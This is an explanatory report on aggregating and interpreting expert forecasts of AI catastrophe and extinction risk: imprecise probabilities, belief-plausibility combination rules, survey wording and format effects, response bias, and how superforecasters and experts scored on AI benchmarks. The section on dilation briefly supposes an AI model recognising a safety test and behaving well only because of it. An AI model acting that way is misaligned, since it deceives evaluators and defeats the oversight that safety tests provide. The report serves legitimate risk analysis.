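A set of probabilities is a formal way to keep several forecasts instead of choosing one. The smallest probability that any member of the set gives to an event is the event's lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. If the set contains forecasts of 0.12% and 20% for a catastrophe, these are its lower and upper probabilities. For no catastrophe they are 80% and 99.88%, because

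upper probability of an event = 1 − lower probability that it does not happen.

The two numbers can be read as betting prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. Someone whose probability is exactly 5% should be willing to buy the ticket for less than 5 cents and sell it for more. Someone whose range is 0.12% to 20% should be willing to buy below 0.12 cents and sell above 20 cents, but may refuse to do either at prices in between.

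When new evidence arrives, each probability in the set changes according to Bayes' rule. After the AI accident in the earlier example, a range of 0.12% to 20% would become 0.6% to 55.6%. The ratio between the odds at the two ends would stay the same, but the gap between them in percentage points would almost triple.

Some official bodies already accept ranges of this kind. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts give bounds on a probability if they don't want to give a single value.

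Some evidence also suggests that a single probability can't fully describe what certain experts believe. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds five red balls and five blue ones. Another holds ten balls, each red or blue, in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, which suggests they consider red and blue equally likely in both. Yet they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability for red in the second urn explains both choices.

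Millner and colleagues asked 29 climate scientists for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their distributions for climate sensitivity, then offered them a choice of bets. A scientist whose median was 3°C, for example, could bet $50 that the true value was above 3°C, or bet $50 on drawing red from an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. Someone who thinks values above and below 3°C are equally likely should not prefer either bet.

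Five of the 29 scientists made choices about climate sensitivity that no single probability could explain. Three of them were among the nine who had shown the same pattern with Ellsberg's urns, and two were among the 20 who had not. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence that ambiguity caused the pattern is weak. The other 24 scientists bet as if they had ordinary probabilities. But climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and Millner and colleagues expect the pattern to be more common for less understood quantities.

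The scientists who made these choices did not have noticeably wider distributions than the others. Reluctance to commit to any distribution seems to be different from having a wide one, so analysts can't measure that reluctance by the width of a scientist's distribution.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends another kind of range. It divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The range runs from "belief", which is the first part alone, to "plausibility", which is the first part plus ignorance.

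Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. These are also the lower and upper probabilities if you consider every possible number of stars from one to four. Someone who estimates from the three seen sides alone would say 1/3.

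The same probability can come from very different mixtures of evidence and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the certainty for a catastrophe by the total certainty for and against. By this method, an expert at 25% could have 25% certainty for, 75% against and no ignorance, or she could have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The plausibility of a catastrophe, which is the certainty for it plus the ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. If she split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead of using Lohn's method, her probability in the second case would be almost 50%.

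Lohn points out that two people whose probabilities of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 250 could still have the same belief in one. Both could be 0.05% certain that it will happen, while one has much more evidence that it won't. They would then disagree about the case against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

To combine two experts' forecasts, Lohn multiplies their certainties. In his example, one expert gives a catastrophe a 15% chance and the other gives it 20%, and neither reserves any probability for not knowing. Their certainties that it will happen multiply to 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their certainties that it won't multiply to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's certainty that it will happen by the other's certainty that it won't and adding the two results.

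Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Multiplying the evidence of two forecasters who both started at 50% gives the same answer. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. The table compares these results with two other interpretations of the same forecasts.

| Interpretation of 15% and 20% | Dempster's rule: belief, plausibility | Yager's rule: belief, plausibility |
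|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| The same, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |
| The rest is ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |

The interpretation changes the belief by up to a factor of ten. This supports Lohn's main recommendation, which is to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An analyst who has only the experts' probabilities must guess which row applies.

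Yager's rule can produce a wide range even when experts agree completely, if they admit no ignorance. If both say exactly 20%, the conflict is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is higher than for the experts who said 15% and 20%. Their combined belief is 4% and their plausibility is 36%. The conflict therefore doesn't measure how much their probabilities differ. Lohn acknowledges that these rules can produce paradoxes and that none of them is always suitable.

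Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but the forecasts of 20% and 0.12% came from people who had studied the same material. With those forecasts and no stated ignorance, Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.02% and a plausibility of 20.1%, a range slightly wider than the gap between the forecasts.

For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, partly because it is externally Bayesian. By the standard definition, this means you get the same result whether everyone learns a new fact before or after you pool their forecasts. Lohn instead says it means that the order in which you combine experts doesn't matter. But order does matter in equal-weight logarithmic pooling if you add experts one at a time, because the last to join gets half the weight.

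### Objections to ranges

The most obvious objection is that an honest range may be too wide to use. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. A very wide range is also hard to narrow. If it runs from 0.01% to 99.99%, updating on evidence that is 100 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't still leaves a range from about 1% to almost 100%.

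Supporters can reply that even a useless range accurately reflects how little the experts collectively know, and that averaging would hide this. The reply is good if the experts at both ends have serious arguments, but poor if the range is wide because one person arbitrarily gave a much smaller probability than everyone else.

A range from the lowest forecast to the highest depends heavily on which experts are included. In the invented panel of five used earlier to compare pooling rules, the forecasts ran from 0.01% to 40%. Changing the lowest to one in a million hardly affected the mean, but it would lower the bottom of the range by a factor of 100. If another 95 people join the panel and all say 2%, the mean falls from 10.5% to 2.4%, but the range is still 0.01% to 40%.

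Keith would reply that the number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to whether it is true, so the 95 newcomers should not automatically narrow the range. But whoever compiles the range must still decide whose views to include, and one person may set an end of it alone if included but has no influence if left out. Reporting only the middle half of the forecasts avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how many people hold each view, which Keith's argument was meant to avoid. It is better to explain the model or argument behind each end of the range, so that readers can reject an end if they find its argument weak.

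Another objection is that new evidence can widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation. Suppose Ana knows that a hidden coin is fair, but can only say that the chance of an unproved theorem being true is between 10% and 90%. A reliable informant, who knows how the coin landed and whether the theorem is true, tells her either that the coin landed heads if and only if the theorem is true, or that it landed heads if and only if the theorem is false. Her probability of heads must now equal her probability that the theorem is true in the first case, and her probability that it is false in the second. Both range from 10% to 90%, so either message replaces her exact 50% with that range.

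The widening is less strange than it looks, because someone who was 70% sure of the theorem would have moved to 70% or 30% for heads, and Ana's range includes the probabilities of all such people. But after hearing the message, Ana might refuse a good bet on the coin that she would have accepted before, so she could have a reason to avoid free information. Evidence about AI may sometimes have a similar effect. When a model behaves well in a safety test, the reassurance this gives depends on the chance that it recognized the test, and people who are very unsure of that chance may also become less sure of the risk.

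A more practical objection is that a decision implies something about the probability even when no one gives a number. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a measure that would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If it cares only about expected costs, the measure is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%. A government that turns the measure down is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it has declined to estimate it.

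However, the decision shows only whether the government puts the risk above or below 1%, and it doesn't require a more precise forecast than that. If every expert's forecast is between 2% and 20%, the government can spend the money without settling their dispute. If the forecasts range from 0.12% to 20%, it knows that the dispute matters, and that whether to spend may depend on the rule it uses to make decisions from a range.

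Using words instead of numbers would be worse. In 1997 Morgan asked the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board what probabilities they associated with "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude, and some members' ranges for "likely" overlapped with others' ranges for "not likely".

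Some researchers who want to keep experts separate still object to putting a range around a probability. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a public draft of the American climate guidance, argues that such ranges usually come from a confusion. People imagine there is a true probability to be uncertain about, as there is a true figure for last year's rainfall, when the probability is itself a statement of uncertainty. This is a good objection to one person saying "5%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%" without explaining what that means, but it doesn't apply to a range that records what different experts said.

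### Whether disagreement measures uncertainty

Experts on an uncertain subject typically disagree, as Cooke (2007) points out. But the amount of disagreement is not a reliable measure of the uncertainty, because the two can be very different.

Some surveys of economic forecasters ask each person for a full probability distribution, which makes it possible to compare disagreement between forecasters with the uncertainty each one states. In 1987 the economists Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros used such a survey and found that the spread between forecasters' best estimates tended to understate the uncertainty they stated. In the LEAP panel on AI, disagreement likewise accounted for only about half of the total variance.

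*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) measures uncertainty about inflation by averaging the variances of individual forecasters' distributions in a European Central Bank survey. This measure doesn't use disagreement between forecasters. When forecasters expect inflation to be below the bank's 2% target a year later, their uncertainty doesn't depend on how far below. Above the target, the average variance rises by 0.86 squared percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation. So if every forecaster expected 4%, there would be no disagreement, but the average variance would typically be about 1.7 squared percentage points higher than if they all expected 2%.

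Experts can also agree closely because they share a mistake. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the recommended values for the speed of light had margins of error that were supposed to allow for every source of error but did not include today's best estimate. According to Millner and colleagues, the scientists who broadly agreed about climate sensitivity in 1995 gave substantially lower values than two later panels, though the later panels had different members and more evidence.

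The ranges that individuals give are often too narrow as well. The CCSP guidance lists laboratory studies in which people gave probability distributions for quantities that the researchers could check. The true value should have fallen outside the 1st to 99th percentile range only 2% of the time, but in these studies it did so between 5% and 50% of the time. If AI experts are similarly overconfident, even a range that covers all of theirs could miss the true value.

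Disagreement can also exaggerate uncertainty. If the reader can identify one expert's mistake, they have no reason to be as unsure as the gap between the experts suggests. But a reader who can't tell who is mistaken, and takes all the experts equally seriously, should be at least as uncertain about a quantity as the disagreement suggests, because each expert's own doubt adds to the uncertainty.

For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, a single probability doesn't show how much the expert who gave it knows. The CCSP draft gives the example of two experts who both put an event at 30%, though one knows the science well and the other knows very little of it. As an exception, the draft allows each of them to give a range, because the range shows how much new information might change their minds.

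A more exact version is to ask each expert what probabilities they might give in five years, after seeing the research done by then, and how likely each one is. Someone at 5% today might expect an 80% chance of falling to 1% and a 20% chance of rising to 21%. These average 5%, and if they didn't, she should change her forecast now to be consistent. Another expert at 5% might expect to stay between 4% and 6%. Both give the same forecast today, but only the first expects the next five years of research to change it much.

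## How much of the disagreement comes from the survey questions

Two people who believe the same thing can give different forecasts because they read the question differently, or because they were given different answer formats that suggest different numbers. If much of the spread in AI forecasts arises this way, it makes more sense to average the answers or ask again with a better question than to report a range, whose ends might reflect misunderstandings instead of rival views. Averaging helps only with random misreadings, though, and doesn't correct a bias that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

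### Similar questions with different answers

AI Impacts tests its wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to three versions of the extinction question from the 2023 survey:

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
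| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Mentioning a specific way to lose control may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

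However, the wording explains very little of the disagreement. Across all 2,637 answers, the differences between the three means make up only 0.6% of the variance. The other 99.4% is variation among people who read the same wording. This calculation uses percentage points, so it mostly reflects the higher answers, and it doesn't show whether people interpreted the same wording differently.

The answer format had a larger effect on the mean. For another question, respondents assumed that human-level AI will exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. That category is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so its mean should not have been lower than the means in the table. Perhaps people gave fewer very high answers because they had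 to leave room for four other outcomes.

When the researchers' forecasts were combined, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should not come 69 years after the first. For both questions, respondents were instructed to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

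Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between answers to the task and occupation questions, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

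Forecast dates also depend on whether a survey fixes the years or the probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the chance of a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group.

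*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey. It reports that asking for years at fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter, but its regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to timelines about 43% shorter. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, which is sensible because the bias can't be measured.

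### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. The AI figure lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so readers could easily have mistaken it for confirmation of both.

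The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again. This time it showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

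The institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that when his team removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. These people may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

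The lower answers aren't necessarily better. During the interview, Karger asked the host to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to one in 70,000, which was closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. But we can't check whether such examples also improve forecasts of extinction, because extinction has no known rate to compare them with.

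As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and no later test seems to have appeared. Both groups probably have more settled views and more practice with probabilities than the public, so the effect on them may be smaller. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would divide the AI experts' 3% by 600, leaving 0.005%.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain this way. Respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI had had more time to notice if their first guess was too high, but they gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

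The last of the three arguments is the strongest. The first is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median was also 5% before the institute changed the question. People may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" without comparing it with other events that have a 5% chance.

The tournament's background notes may also have anchored its participants. The notes for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, and four were exactly 5%. Both groups had the notes, so the notes can't easily explain why the AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but they may have drawn some forecasts closer together.

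Ordinary rounding has smaller effects. If people round to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% can stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, a range over which the odds roughly triple. This rounding hides disagreement because people with different beliefs give the same answer.

Rounding down to zero exaggerates disagreement on a ratio scale, because any positive probability is infinitely many times larger than zero. Between 3% and 6% of the answers to four extinction questions in the tournament were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave most of them. Some of these forecasters may have meant that extinction was impossible, while others may have rounded down to avoid counting decimal places.

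### What counts as a catastrophe

Headline numbers often describe different events. The table compares four thresholds and the answers that went with them.

| Study | Harm that counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "dangerous capabilities" | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
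| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | Death of 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% (AI experts), 2.13% (superforecasters) |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Death of everyone | 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

The tournament's definition of catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths as the threshold in the first row. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the deaths must also happen within five years.

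The tournament shows how much a definition can matter, because the same groups answered both of its questions. Moving from extinction to catastrophe multiplied the odds at the AI experts' median by 4.4 and at the superforecasters' by 5.7. Suppose an article contrasts the AI experts' 12% with the superforecasters' 0.38% and says that both are about "AI doom". The odds differ by a factor of 36, which can be split into two parts:

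36 ≈ 4.4 (definition) × 8.1 (group).

On a logarithmic scale, the definition accounts for 41% of that gap. Splitting the gap the other way, using the superforecasters' 5.7-fold change and the 6.3-fold difference between the groups on catastrophe, gives 49%. So nearly half of this apparent disagreement would disappear if the article compared answers to the same question, but the groups' odds would still differ by a factor of six to eight.

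Different definitions can't explain that remainder, because both groups were forecasting the same event. People can still interpret the same definition differently, but "extinction" leaves less room for this than most terms. The ratio between the groups was also slightly larger for extinction than for catastrophe, which sounds vaguer. If vagueness were the main cause of the disagreement, you would expect the reverse.

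Vagueness is a more serious problem for the other two studies. AI Impacts concedes that its respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, and some of them named risks other than extinction in their written comments. Two researchers could agree completely about what AI will do and still give different answers if only one of them considers permanent rule by machines as bad as extinction.

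Saeri and colleagues combined several kinds of harm in one scale. If AI-assisted cyberattacks cost $150 billion and killed nobody, an expert thinking about money would call that catastrophic, while one thinking about deaths might call it negligible. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the finding that 18 of 24 risks exceed 10% depends partly on how the researchers set the thresholds.

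### Who answers

A survey's results can also depend on who responds. The response rate was 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, 20% for Zhang and colleagues' main sample, and 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey. With rates this low, the results are compatible with almost any views among the people who didn't reply. Half of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extinction risk of at least 5%, but they were only about 7.5% of the researchers contacted. If everyone else would have given less than 5%, the median for all the researchers contacted could be close to zero.

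The case that worried people weren't much more likely to reply to the survey therefore has to rest on other evidence. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of extinction risk was still 5%.

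That last result is good evidence against the idea that the median came from people who were strongly worried about AI. It doesn't completely rule out bias, since uninterested people who accept an invitation may differ from uninterested people who delete it. The known differences between groups also don't all bias the results in the same direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply but gave higher median risks, so a more representative sample might have been more worried.

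Who chooses to take part can also bias a smaller study in either direction. The tournament experts' links to effective altruism probably raised their median forecast. But Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks. He also recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others declined for similar reasons, the true gap between experts and superforecasters could be wider than the published one.

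The Forecasting Research Institute chose the people who gave the 20% and 0.12% forecasts for their opposing views, so the gap shows that informed people can hold either view, but not how common each view is. An average that gives the camps equal weight reflects how many people the institute invited from each. This matters more for pooling forecasts than for reporting a range, because recruitment affects how often a view appears in the sample, but not how sincerely people hold it.

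### A forecast of what other people will say

In 2025 the institute misreported the answers to a question in its LEAP survey. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030. It then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, as if it had asked how likely each scenario was.

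*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that estimates of what share of the panel will choose a scenario aren't probabilities. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure.

The difference can be large. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

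0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15% = 20.5%.

If her answer of 20% were reported as a probability, it would double her real forecast of 10%. Suppose Ben has exactly the same expectations but misreads the question and enters his probability, 10%. The results would then show a disagreement between two people with the same expectations. At least one respondent later said that he had misread the question, which ran to more than three pages including its scenarios.

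The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that someone has to score the answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was. A survey could avoid the problem by asking people separately for their own probability of the scenario and their forecast of the panel's vote.

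The correction doesn't fix every problem with the question. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes. A forecaster who expected less than that could only choose the closest scenario, so a forecast for "slow" could include futures with much less progress than the scenario described. The mistake affected one of the report's 18 questions, but that question was the closest to what most readers want to know.

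### Two checks on a spread of forecasts

Clarifying a survey question can show whether its wording caused the spread in answers. Ideally, the same people answer both versions, though randomly chosen groups also allow a fair comparison. AI Impacts made its extinction question more precise by adding a limit of 100 years. The standard deviation barely changed, from 23 points to 22.2, and the range covered by the middle half of the answers went from 19 points to 19.9. Uncertainty about the deadline evidently didn't divide the researchers who answered, although both versions kept the vague reference to disempowerment.

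Another check is whether people repeat their own answers. Suppose each answer combines a person's settled view with a random error that is independent each time. The difference between two answers from the same person then has twice the variance of a single error, so

error variance = variance of the differences / 2.

For small probabilities, it is best to estimate the noise using the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Suppose a panel's answers have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, and so a variance of 1. If the differences between people's first and second answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.4, the error variance is half of 0.4², or 0.08, so only 8% of the variance in the panel's answers is noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the share rises to 72%.

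Asking everyone four times and averaging each person's answers would reduce the panel's standard deviation from 1 to 0.97 in the first case and to 0.68 in the second. In the first case, a reader could conclude that the forecasters really hold different views.

The timing of the second survey matters because people may remember their answers after a day, and may have good reasons to change them after a few years. Zhang and colleagues compared 49 researchers' answers with those the same people gave in the 2016 survey. Their combined date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that individuals repeated their answers, because a group's date can stay the same while its members move in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated an earlier LEAP question to its panel in 2026, but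 again, a change in the average can't show how consistent each person was.

The best evidence that forecasters hold settled views on extinction comes from the 2022 tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Anyone who had answered carelessly or misunderstood the question would have had plenty of time to notice.

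Even consistent answers can depend on the format. The college graduates might have said 5% every time the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million every time it showed them the examples and asked for odds. The second survey should use a different format from the first. If Ana still gives a probability a hundred times Ben's when both answer in odds, their disagreement is probably about AI.

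## Whether short-run accuracy tells us whose AI risk estimates to trust

When two forecasters really disagree about AI, we can try to choose between them by checking who has been right about it so far, but the one with the better record may not know how likely a catastrophe is. This check was hardly possible when the 2022 tournament ended. By late 2026, dozens of its questions and many later ones had known answers, and some groups had clearly done better than others. But these questions were mostly about things like test scores, revenue and hydrogen prices.

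### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, also found it unclear whether generalist forecasters outperform experts.

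Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened on four measures.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
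| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. When an event happens, the ratio of the probabilities two forecasters gave it measures how strongly the event favors one forecaster over the other, so the Olympiad result favors the experts by 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models produced all four. If we count them as a single question, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

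The experts did better on AI but not overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the median expert forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood AI better, or perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress quickly.

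Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and predicting no change does well on both. But the no-change algorithm would also give extinction a probability of zero every year, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to score that forecast as wrong.

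The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. For these questions, pooling forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

### What a correlation near zero can rule out

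The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates than everyone else.

If the comparison included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.15. That rules out a strong relationship between measured accuracy and risk estimates, but skill could still be more closely related to those estimates, because luck also affects a score on 38 questions. If lasting skill explains only a quarter of the variance in the accuracy scores, the measured correlation would be half the correlation between skill and risk estimates, since the square root of a quarter is a half. A correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then still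 be compatible with the result.

Even a correlation of that size would not change a pooled forecast much. For any set of weights,

weighted mean = simple mean + r × (standard deviation of the weights / mean weight) × standard deviation of the forecasts,

where r is the correlation between the weights and the forecasts. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the forecasters' odds have a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean. A correlation of 0.15 would then change the pooled odds by a factor of 1.4, and a correlation of 0.3 would change them by a factor of 2. Both are small compared with the factor of eight between the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for extinction by 2100. A method that gives two people nearly all the weight, as the classical model sometimes does, could change the answer much more, but with a correlation this weak the change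 would mostly be luck.

The null result doesn't rule out a relationship between short-run accuracy and AI risk estimates. The institute chose everyone in the tournament for skill or knowledge, and a relationship that exists among people in general can disappear in a selected group. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a far larger gap than between any two groups in the tournament. The 38 questions also covered several subjects, so somebody who understood AI unusually well could still have a mediocre score because of the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture.

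The result also doesn't mean that high and low estimates of extinction risk are equally likely to be right. One side may have much better arguments about 2100 even though its members weren't noticeably more accurate on questions about 2024.

### Later records of AI forecasts

Some later forecasters did much better on AI. Epoch AI, a research group, helped review a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. They mostly found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and many were early in AI careers. They were also unusually worried. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

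| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
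| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but far off on revenue and public concern. Epoch AI suggests that there is not as much good data to extrapolate from when forecasting effects on the wider world.

Epoch AI also compared the respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason not to conclude that worried people forecast AI better. A year of benchmark results didn't show whose timelines to trust, and benchmarks are much less closely related to extinction than to timelines.

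In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Some of the questions came from LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
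| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

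Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in early 2025 that AI might reach human level by 2030, so a skeptic could suspect him of picking favorable examples. But he also reports his own misses, and AI passed several of the forecast levels well before the deadline.

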